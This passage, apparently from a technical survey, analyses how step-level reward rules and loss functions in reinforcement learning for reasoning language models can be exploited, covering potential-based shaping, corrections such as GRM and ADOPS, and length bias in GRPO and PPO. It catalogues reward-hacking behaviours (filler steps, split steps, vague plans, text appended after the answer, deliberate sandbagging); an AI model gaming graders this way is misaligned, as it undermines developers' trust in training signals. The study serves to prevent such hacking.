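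Xiang and colleagues mainly blame a rule that gave zero reward to any response over the length limit. The number of marks stayed much more varied when they trained without that rule, but that run also used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The formula may also have contributed, because it can penalize the opening part of a successful solution. If the scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, the opening part has an advantage of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Dropping the marks avoids that penalty, because a response with only one part always has an advantage of zero.

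The exact rule mattered less in this study than in the PURE experiments. Xiang and colleagues also tried subtracting the final score from each earlier score, and subtracting the group's average score. With all three versions, the model could solve a similar number of problems when given several attempts. Training lasted only 230 steps and was meant to prepare the model for later training on checked answers, so a rule with bad long-term incentives had less time to harm the model.

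*PRPO* (2026) protects step boundaries by taking them out of the policy's direct control. It divides the text where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, using a fixed number of points at least a set distance apart, and a grader scores the text between them. The policy therefore can't create more steps by writing more headings or line breaks. It can still influence the division, because its uncertainty determines the points, but this is much harder to exploit than a line break.

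Another way is to make the step boundaries irrelevant to the reward. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) merges neighbouring steps that get the same judgement into a single "thought" and gives each thought one reward, so splitting a correct step does not change the reward. In the splitting example, if the error lies in the middle, the four-step and twenty-step solutions both become three thoughts, with an incorrect one between two correct ones. The method depends on consistent judgements, because a correct passage becomes three thoughts if the grader mistakenly marks one step in the middle as incorrect.

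### What each rule rewards

Two further rules use the scores of partial solutions. One takes only the last score, which suits graders that estimate the chance of eventual success. The other rewards each step for the difference it makes to the score. The two are closely related, because the differences cancel when added:

$$(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_n - s_{n-1}) = s_n - s_0$$

If every difference is rewarded, the rewards therefore add up to $s_n - s_0$, the last score minus a starting value that the policy can't change. If a rule leaves out the first difference, the total is $s_n - s_1$, and the policy can increase it by getting a low score on the first step. The Delta rule from the previous section subtracts the next score from each score, so its total depends on the first score instead of the last.

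The table's middle column lists ways the policy can raise its reward without reasoning better, and the last column lists what a developer would see during training.

| Rule | Behaviour it rewards | Visible sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Adding filler and splitting steps, if scores are positive | Length and step count rise while accuracy falls |
| Average | Splitting sound steps to dilute an error; repeating steps that score above the average | Step count rises faster than the content |
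| Minimum | Vague plans, few steps and harmless replies, since any extra step may lower the score | Step count falls, and some responses contain no answer |
| Last score | An ending that the grader approves, whatever came before it | New material appears after the answer |
| Difference from the previous score | Visible gains at each step; a weak opening, if the first difference doesn't count | Opening scores fall while later gains grow |

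## Shaping rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Rewarding the change in score at each step stops the total reward from growing with the number of steps, but this reward can still change which response is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out what form an added reward must take to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Their theorem also holds for written reasoning, but it permits a much narrower range of added rewards there than one might expect.

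### The theorem and its proof

A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. The shaping reward for a step that takes the solution from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used for the other rewards. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal for the original reward plus $F$ exactly when it is optimal for the original reward alone.

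For a response with $n$ steps, the proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. From step $k$ onwards, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_{k+2}) - \gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})\big] + \dots = \gamma^{\,n-k+1}\,\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of the finished response, $\Phi(s_{n+1})$, is zero, only $-\Phi(s_k)$ remains. The shaped return is therefore $G'_k = G_k - \Phi(s_k)$, and averaging over what happens after an action gives

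$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The term $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in state $s$, so the action with the highest $Q$ also has the highest $Q'$. Every policy's expected return from the prompt falls by the same amount, $\Phi(p)$, so the ranking of suboptimal policies doesn't change either.

The proof holds even if the potential is a poor guide. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) checked this in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, using a task with three states where the best policy is to move forward twice. One of the potentials they tried was deliberately misleading, with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task's reward. It lowered the value of the starting state from 0.90 to −5.05, but moving forward remained the best policy.

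Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, an added reward without this form may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task. With a reward of this form, Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent would have had no shaping reward to gain from riding in circles. Returning to the starting point brings the agent back to the same potential, so without discounting, the shaping rewards for the lap add up to zero.

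### The potential has to end at zero

Each step of a written response makes the text longer, so no state occurs twice. This means any step reward can be written as a difference of potentials, and requiring that form excludes nothing. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the total of the step scores so far. Without discounting, the difference in $\Phi$ between one state and the next is the score of the step between them. Even the plain sum that rewarded padding fits this form. Whether shaping is safe in text therefore depends on whether the potential is zero at the end.

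Take the two answers from the example of summed scores, the right answer A with four steps and the wrong answer B with fifteen filler steps. If the running total has to return to zero at the end, the last step gives back everything that the earlier steps earned:

| Answer | Shaping before the last step | Shaping at the last step | Outcome reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +2.6 | −2.6 | 5 | 5 |
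| B | +8.4 | −8.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without the end condition, the totals were 8.5 and 9.0, and the wrong answer won.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, state that when episodes have a finite length, the only requirement on the potential is that it be zero in terminal states. They trained simulated robots with a potential learned from a vision-language model's comparisons of pairs of images. Their potential meets this requirement and stays below 0.9 in all other states, while reaching the goal earns 1. The final step to the goal therefore still has a positive reward after shaping. The theorem doesn't need this, but it gives the agent an immediate incentive to finish.

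For language models, the case to check is a response that hits the length limit. If the training code doesn't treat the cut-off as an end, it never subtracts the shaping reward that B has accumulated, so B keeps it.

### Under a policy gradient, shaping is a baseline

The theorem implies that shaping should not change where training ends up, but it also limits what shaping can do during training. With full returns, potential shaping changes the return-to-go of step $k$ from $G_k$ to $G_k - \Phi(s_k)$. The subtracted term depends only on text written before step $k$, so it meets the condition of the baseline lemma. Shaping therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged for every policy, not just the optimal ones.

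A good step raises the potential and earns $\Phi(s_{k+1})$ in its own reward, but the next step's reward contains $-\Phi(s_{k+1})$. A full return-to-go includes both terms, so they cancel and the step gets no net credit for raising the potential.

Shaping can still change how noisy the gradient estimates are. If the potential equals the value $V(s)$, the shaped return is already the usual estimate of the advantage. A poor potential makes the gradient estimates noisier. In the earlier example of two equally likely steps, a baseline of 10.5 gave the correct gradient in every sample. A potential of −20 gives estimates of 15.5 and −15, which still average 0.25, but it takes many more samples to get close to that average.

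Shaping has another route if training uses a learned value function. PPO's surprise at each step becomes

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

so shaped rewards with a value network $V$ give the same result as unshaped rewards with the predictions $V + \Phi$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the policy update relies partly on those predictions. A good potential then supplies sensible values before the network has learned any. Once the network has learned the shaped returns, it predicts the original value minus $\Phi$, the two potentials cancel, and the advantage is gone. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a similar result for algorithms that learn $Q$-values. An agent that receives potential shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose initial $Q$-values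 come from the potential.

Basic GRPO has no value network and gives each response a single reward. If a developer adds up the shaping rewards for a whole response, the total is $-\Phi(p)$, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Subtracting the group mean removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. In the earlier group with two right and two wrong answers, a potential of 0.5 for the prompt turns the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, but the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training is therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, even though the developer also ran a grader.

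A step reward that changes the average update computed from full returns must therefore violate one of the theorem's conditions. It may still be useful, but a separate argument is needed to show that it is safe.

### Delta and advice about actions

The Delta rule of Gao and colleagues is not potential shaping, although it resembles it in replacing each step's score with its difference from the next step's score. Under potential shaping, the return-to-go from step $k$ is $R - \Phi(s_k)$, where $R$ is the outcome reward and the potential $\Phi(s_k)$ is fixed before the policy writes step $k$. Under Delta, the return-to-go is $R + r_k$ for every step before the last, where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ itself, so Delta favours steps that the grader scores highly.

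Suppose a right answer earns 5 and the policy can open a solution in two ways. A vague plan scores 0.98 and leads to a right answer 60 per cent of the time. A useful calculation scores 0.80 and leads to a right answer 62 per cent of the time. The calculation has the higher expected outcome reward, 3.10 against 3.00. But Delta adds the opening's score to the return, which gives the plan 3.98 and the calculation 3.90, so training favours the plan. A score advantage of $\Delta r$ outweighs any loss in the chance of success smaller than $\Delta r / 5$.

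The total reward for a whole response is less distorted, because it contains only the first step's score. The distortion comes from combining Delta with returns-to-go. Returns-to-go leave earlier rewards out of a step's credit because a step normally can't affect them, but under Delta a step can change the rewards that come before it.

Delta turns out to be a version of an older method. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe how Wiewiora and others extended potentials from states to pairs of a state and an action:

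$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

Without discounting, setting $\Phi(s,a)$ to minus the step's score gives $r_k - r_{k+1}$, which is Delta. The shaped action values are $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$. Because the potential differs between actions, the action with the highest shaped value may no longer be the best, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses. For Delta, that would mean subtracting each step's score before comparing steps.

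An agent that stores action values can make this correction whenever it acts. A language model trained by policy gradient samples from probabilities that the uncorrected returns have already changed, so a correction at that point comes too late. A developer could instead subtract $r_k$ from each return before the update, but this would cancel Delta's effect, since $R + r_k - r_k = R$.

Behboudian and colleagues found a related flaw in a later method, which learns a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trains. Its developers had wrongly claimed that the optimal policy stays the same if the potential starts at zero. After Behboudian and colleagues added the missing correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own solution biases the agent towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. One could phase out step scores in the same way and finish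 training on the outcome reward alone. But if the policy has nearly stopped producing right answers by then, it will have little left to learn from.

### Two corrections tested on stored answers

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods that turn an arbitrary step reward into one that preserves the optimal policy. The first, generalized reward matching (GRM), subtracts the response's mean step reward from each step's reward:

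$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j$$

The corrected rewards add up to zero over a response, so its total reward is the outcome reward, however many steps it has.

The second, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), compares returns directly. Let $P$ be the sum of the step rewards from a given state onwards, and let $B$ be the highest such sum under an optimal policy, or zero if that is negative. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding the correction to the original step rewards gives

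$$\text{right answer: } 1 + \max(P, B) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answer: } \min(P,\ 1 + B - \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Any right answer now gets at least $1 + B$ and any wrong answer gets less. If $B = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a wrong answer whose steps earned 8 is cut to 3.9, while a right answer whose steps earned 2 is raised to 4.

Forbes and colleagues tested both corrections on the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, an examination benchmark that covers many subjects. Every line of reasoning has a label of +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which answers had the highest total reward. Ideally, every right answer would share the top place and no wrong answer would reach it. The table gives the share of all answers in each category, in per cent:

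| Reward | Right, top | Right, not top | Wrong, top | Wrong, not top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The 44.8 per cent of false negatives under the original reward must include many answers that lost to another right answer, because adding up the labels ranks a long right answer above a short one. The wrong answers in top place are more worrying. They make up 3.2 of the 10.6 per cent of answers that came top, or nearly a third, compared with about a fifth for Delta. Delta's total contains only the first step's label, so many answers tie. Its false positives probably come mostly from questions where no stored answer is right and a wrong one with a good first step comes top.

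The zeros for GRM follow from its definition, which makes its total equal the outcome reward. Forbes and colleagues tested these rewards on stored answers and didn't train a model on any of them, so the table shows which existing answers each reward would favour, not what a policy would learn to write.

GRM's effect in a training run would depend on how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the policy has written ten steps, each scored 0.5. If it finishes correctly with an eleventh step scored 0.5, the mean is 0.5, every corrected step reward is zero, and the return-to-go is 1. If it instead writes ten filler steps, each scored 1.0, and ends with a wrong answer, the mean is 0.75, each filler step earns 0.25, and the return-to-go is 2.5. The first ten steps lose a total of 2.5, but the return-to-go excludes that loss because those steps came before the choice.

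The totals over the whole responses are 1 and 0, as intended, but the filler looks better from the eleventh step on. As in Delta, this happens because the mean includes later scores, so a step can change the rewards of the steps before it. Giving every step the whole response's total would remove the loophole, but the step rewards would then have no effect.

### Rewards for progress

If the policy's own chance of success can't add anything as a potential, a different model's chance of success might. Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring progress under a separate policy, which they call the prover. They estimate how often the prover would complete the solution correctly before and after a step, and reward the change. Writing $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\mu$ for the prover, the credit for a step is

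$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[V^{\mu}(s') - V^{\mu}(s)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If the two are the same, the progress term is the policy's own advantage, and the expected update is just $1 + \alpha$ times the update from the outcome reward. The prover also can't be too weak or too strong, because if it always fails or always succeeds, the progress term is the same for good and bad steps.

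A convenient prover is the policy itself, given several attempts at the problem. The prover succeeds if any attempt is right. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 5 per cent chance of success and another leaves it with 1 per cent. With eight attempts, the chances rise to $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34 per cent, and $1 - 0.99^8$, or 8 per cent. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 26, which makes it far easier to detect in a limited number of samples. On an easy problem, extra attempts shrink the gap instead. Chances of 90 and 60 per cent both rise above 99.9 per cent, and the reward for choosing the better step nearly disappears.

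Progress under a prover is a difference of potentials, so the end condition applies here too. Once the answer is written, the prover's chance of success is 1 or 0, the same as the outcome reward. If the algorithm summed progress from step $k$ to the end, it would get $R - V^{\mu}(s_k)$. The prover's estimate would then be a baseline, with no effect on the expected update. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which lets the prover influence the policy but loses the theorem's guarantee. The policy can then be rewarded for a step that makes a problem easy for the prover but leaves the policy unable to finish it.

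They reported accuracy more than 6 per cent higher than with outcome rewards alone, and a five- to sixfold gain in sample efficiency. The theorem can't explain that gain, because the method relies on rewards that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

### A discount that depends on length

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up invariance. It argues that the original goal does not account for length, so preserving its optimal policies would also preserve those that write more than they need to.

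Their method divides each response at points where the policy was uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, it makes the model stop reasoning and answer at once, within a limit of, for example, 16 tokens. The share of correct answers over several attempts is the potential $\Phi$. The credit for segment $k$ is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,\big[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big]$$

The discount $\gamma_k$ falls linearly with segment length, from 1 for a very short segment to a floor of 0.9 for a long one. If a segment raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8, the term in brackets is 0.25 without a discount and 0.16 at the floor. A long segment therefore has to raise the potential more than a short one to get the same credit. The discount also subtracts more when the potential is already high, which discourages long stretches of text once the model can answer.

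With this rule, a right answer always gets more credit than a wrong one as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.5, because each segment of a right answer gets at least $1 - \alpha$ and each segment of a wrong one gets at most $\alpha$. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.3$, so the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The guarantee applies only to finished answers, so the policy can still favor a shorter approach that fails slightly more often.

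Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with ordinary GRPO and with meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), an earlier method that uses the same kind of potential. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens per response:

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
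| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

With SHAPE, all three models gave more accurate and shorter responses, and estimating the potential at eight boundaries added 17 per cent overhead to training. All three also scored higher with SHAPE than with GRPO outside mathematics, on competitive programming problems. These results are good evidence for the recipe as a whole. The length-dependent discount accounts for only part of the shortening. With the discount fixed at 0.9 for segments of any length, the DeepSeek model's responses on two AIME sets were 13 and 22 per cent longer than with full SHAPE, but still about a fifth shorter than with GRPO.

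MRT gives each segment the reward $R + \alpha\,[R - \Phi(s_k)]$, where $\Phi(s_k)$ is the potential at the start of the segment. Ai and colleagues argue that this encourages sandbagging, where the policy first makes its position worse and then collects a bonus for recovering. In their MRT run, the share of segments that lowered the potential did spike late in training. But their explanation is doubtful, because $\Phi(s_k)$ is already fixed when the segment begins and so acts only as a baseline. The segment that lowered the potential gets no credit for the later bonus, so the expected gradient contains no incentive to sandbag. The spikes need another explanation, such as noise or an effect of clipping.

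The other explanation is for a run in which performance collapsed with the floor at 0.7. Ai and colleagues point out that at this floor a segment can get a negative shaping reward for real progress. For example, the reward is −0.013 when the potential rises from 5/8 to 7/8. But the sign matters little, because subtracting $\Phi(s_k)$ shifts the reward of every segment from the same state by the same amount. The lower floor also triples the largest possible penalty for length, from 0.03 to 0.09 after weighting. The formula better supports their simpler suggestion, that the policy avoided this penalty by ending its reasoning too early.

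### When the best actions stay best

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of all actions, which is more than a developer needs. It is enough that the action that looks best under the step rewards is also best for the outcome. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state this as a condition. Let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h)$ be the actions with the highest achievable total of step rewards after a history $h$, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ the actions with the highest achievable outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

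$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

The proof is that, if the condition holds, a policy that maximises the step rewards can only choose actions that are also best for the outcome. If the condition fails somewhere, such a policy can choose an action there that is best for the step rewards but not for the outcome.

The condition concerns cumulative values, so a single misleading score doesn't necessarily violate it. A tie can violate it, because the policy has no reason to avoid a useless action that is exactly as good as the best one under the step rewards. Wu and colleagues also give a margin for error. If the best action's outcome value is at least 0.1 higher than that of every worse action, step-reward values that are everywhere within 0.05 of the outcome values are accurate enough.

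The researchers tested the condition in a small task where they could compute the best policy exactly. An agent has to identify a hidden target. It can either use imperfect tools to gather evidence, with a penalty for each use, or answer and end the episode. Small transformers trained on the final outcome behaved much like the optimal planner. Those trained to maximise the immediate gain from each tool behaved like a rule that looks only one step ahead. When the researchers added potential shaping to the outcome reward, along with a bounded disturbance that cancelled over the episode, the agents again resembled the optimal planner.

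In another experiment, they varied the weight given to later gains when crediting an action. The best actions matched those of the one-step rule when later gains had no weight, and those of the optimal planner when they had full weight. The trained agents switched from resembling the rule to resembling the planner at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. On the test histories, violations of the condition disappeared only between 0.90 and 0.95. The agents therefore improved steadily as violations became rarer, and their performance levelled off once there were none.

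The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when given the task in words. The tasks were still small, with a fixed list of actions and hand-written step rewards. For open-ended reasoning, nobody can compute the best continuation after every history, so a developer can look for violations of the condition but can't verify that it holds.

### A bonus for well-reasoned right answers

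A reward can also leave wrong answers at zero and use the grader only to distinguish between right ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a grader on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces that all led to right answers. A language-model judge had compared each pair for coherence, sound steps, unnecessary branches and repetition. The grader gives a whole trace a score $q$, which a sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1. The reward is

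$$r = R\,\big[\,1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(q)\,\big]$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.2$, a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues state that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies, and they derive the reward from potential shaping. They set the potential of the prompt to zero and the potential of the finished response to its quality score. The shaping rewards therefore add up to that score rather than to zero, so the end condition fails. The potential also depends on whether the final answer is right, which isn't settled midway through a response.

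A small example shows that the claim is false as stated. The checker gives a reward of 1 to two right answers with quality values of 0.9 and 0.5, so a policy that always writes either one is optimal. The new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.90, so only a policy that always writes the first remains optimal.

The reward comes closer to meeting the weaker condition of Wu and colleagues. If the policy can learn to solve a problem every time, it earns the most by writing a correct answer of the highest quality, which is also optimal for the checker. The condition can fail when success is uncertain. Suppose one approach succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a quality value of 0.1, and another succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a value of 0.9. Their expected rewards are 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74 and 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.78, so the less reliable approach wins. The multiplier limits this problem, because an approach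 can lose only to one that succeeds at least 80 per cent as often.

As with the split steps in *ScalePRM*, GRPO can magnify the effect of a small bonus. If every answer in a group is right, half with a reward of 0.98 and half with 0.90, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the checker alone, they would all be zero, so on problems that the policy always solves, the learning signal comes entirely from the grader.

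Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the checker alone, on the checker with their grader, and on the checker with ReasonFlux-PRM, an existing step grader, in the same formula. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five science and general reasoning benchmarks, followed by the average on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Checker only | With ReasonFlux-PRM | With the new grader |
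| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

Models trained with the new grader were 2 to 4 points more accurate than models trained with the checker alone in all six comparisons. A judge also preferred their reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because the judge was the same language model that supplied the preferences used to train the grader. The reward that produced the accuracy gains changes the goal slightly, but it still scores every right answer well above every wrong one.

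## Length drift from the loss function and from length rewards

Responses can grow or shrink during training even when no grader scores the steps. The cause can be a deliberate reward for length or a division in the training code that nobody intended as a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without example solutions, and its responses grew longer throughout training. Many researchers took this growth as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of it may have come from the GRPO loss.

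### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage $\hat A_i$, but then averages over the tokens:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $i$ runs over the $G$ responses to a problem and $t$ over the $L_i$ tokens of response $i$. The update therefore weights each token by $\hat A_i/L_i$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token's weight is −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so the update discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as much. Among right answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones more strongly than those of long ones.

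The policy gradient contains no such division, because the log-probability of a response is the plain sum over its tokens. With the division, training follows the gradient of a different reward. If we ignore clipping and treat the group's mean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as constants, that reward is

$$\tilde R(y) = \frac{R(y) - b}{\sigma\,|y|}$$

An approach that succeeds with probability $q$ and takes $L$ tokens is then worth $(q-b)/(\sigma L)$ on average. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, so $b = 0.5$. An approach that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens is worth less than one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time in 200, since 0.3/1,000 is smaller than 0.1/200. When $q < b$, extra length raises the value instead, so an approach that succeeds 40 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens is worth more than one that succeeds 45 per cent of the time in 200.

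In this formula, the division has no effect on length if every length has the same success rate. Then $q = b$ everywhere and the value is zero at any length, because the smaller penalty for long wrong answers cancels the smaller credit for long right ones. The drift comes from situations where the policy can detect whether it is likely to succeed. After an error that it can't repair, $q$ is close to zero, and every further token reduces the penalty. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so there is no drift.

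*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO and that the bias has little effect there. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that computes one probability ratio per response and clips whole responses. This clipping could upset the balance by removing unequal numbers of right and wrong responses.

### Two corrected losses

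Liu and colleagues remove both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right":

$$J_{\text{Dr}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right], \qquad A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

Their code divides the sum by a constant, such as the maximum response length, which scales the update without changing its direction. Apart from clipping and a constant factor, the update is the same as RLOO's.

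Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, keep the standard deviation and divide by the total number of tokens in the group:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

All tokens in a group now count equally. A little of the old bias remains because the total includes each response's own length. If the other fifteen responses contain 7,500 tokens, lengthening a wrong answer from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the divisor from 7,600 to 8,500, which weakens the push on each token by 11 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under GRPO.

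Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept getting longer after the reward levelled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, without a loss in reasoning performance. The two methods differ in two ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the length divisor alone.

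The token-level loss in *DAPO* had a small effect on accuracy. Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 by averaging over 32 attempts:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the limit | 36 |
| + a looser upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a penalty near the length limit | 41 |
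| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dropping problems that are always or never solved | 50 |

DAPO kept the token-level loss mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. GRPO averages the loss within each response first, so very long responses full of gibberish and repeated words had been penalized too little per token.

Other evidence on the size of the bias is mixed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *R²PO* (2026) measured responses to 100 grade-school problems and found that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens while right ones stayed at 212. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used Dr. GRPO to repeat its experiments on learning from right or wrong answers, and the trends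 in accuracy didn't change. Dr. GRPO's correction seems to affect length much more than accuracy.

### PPO and the fear of finishing

PPO's objective doesn't divide by response length either, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text fills a context of fixed length. Several well-known reports of reasoning growing longer under PPO used implementations that divide by response length.

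Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for PPO to lengthen wrong answers. Suppose the only reward is $r$, which arrives at the last of $T$ tokens and is negative for a wrong answer. If the value network's predictions barely change along the way, the only large surprise comes at the end, $\delta = r - V(s_{T-1})$. With $\gamma = 1$, a token $k$ places before the end gets an advantage of about $\lambda^k\delta$, so the average over the response is

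$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lambda^k\,\delta = \frac{\delta\,(1-\lambda^T)}{T(1-\lambda)} \approx \frac{\delta}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise of −0.5 gives an average of −0.1 over 100 tokens and −0.01 over 1,000. The loss is the negative of this average, so it is lower for longer wrong answers. For right answers, the signs reverse, so shorter ones have lower loss.

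To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer.

That correlation is weak evidence, because the formula makes the loss of a long response smaller whatever caused its length. The argument also depends on three assumptions:

- **The code divides by $T$.** This is the same divisor that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO implementations. Without it, the total is about $20\,\delta$ for any response longer than about a hundred tokens, and the preference for length in the formula disappears.
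- **The value network keeps being surprised.** If every attempt earns −0.5, a network that has learned this predicts −0.5, and $\delta$ is zero.
- **Its predictions hardly move between tokens.** The theorem allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest surprise before the end. To guarantee the sign at 1,000 tokens with $\delta = -0.5$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0005.

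A weaker version of the argument holds without the divisor. Suppose the value network wrongly predicts 0 throughout a problem that the policy always fails. Ending the answer now has an advantage of −0.5. With $\lambda = 0.95$, continuing and ending 100 tokens later gives the current token an advantage of −0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about −0.003, so the update favours longer answers. At $\lambda = 1$ both choices would get −0.5, and with an accurate network both would get zero. This kind of length growth is a sign that the value network's predictions are too high on hard problems.

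Fatemi and colleagues also object to Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. That is true of the value of the loss, but each token's contribution to the gradient still shrinks as the response gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues instead prove that a negative advantage makes the final end-of-text token less likely. The same update also makes every other token in the response less likely, which raises the chance of stopping earlier, so the proof doesn't show that the update favors longer responses overall.

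### The KL penalty as a cost per token

A KL penalty can shorten responses for a simpler reason. The log-ratio that it charges for is a sum over tokens:

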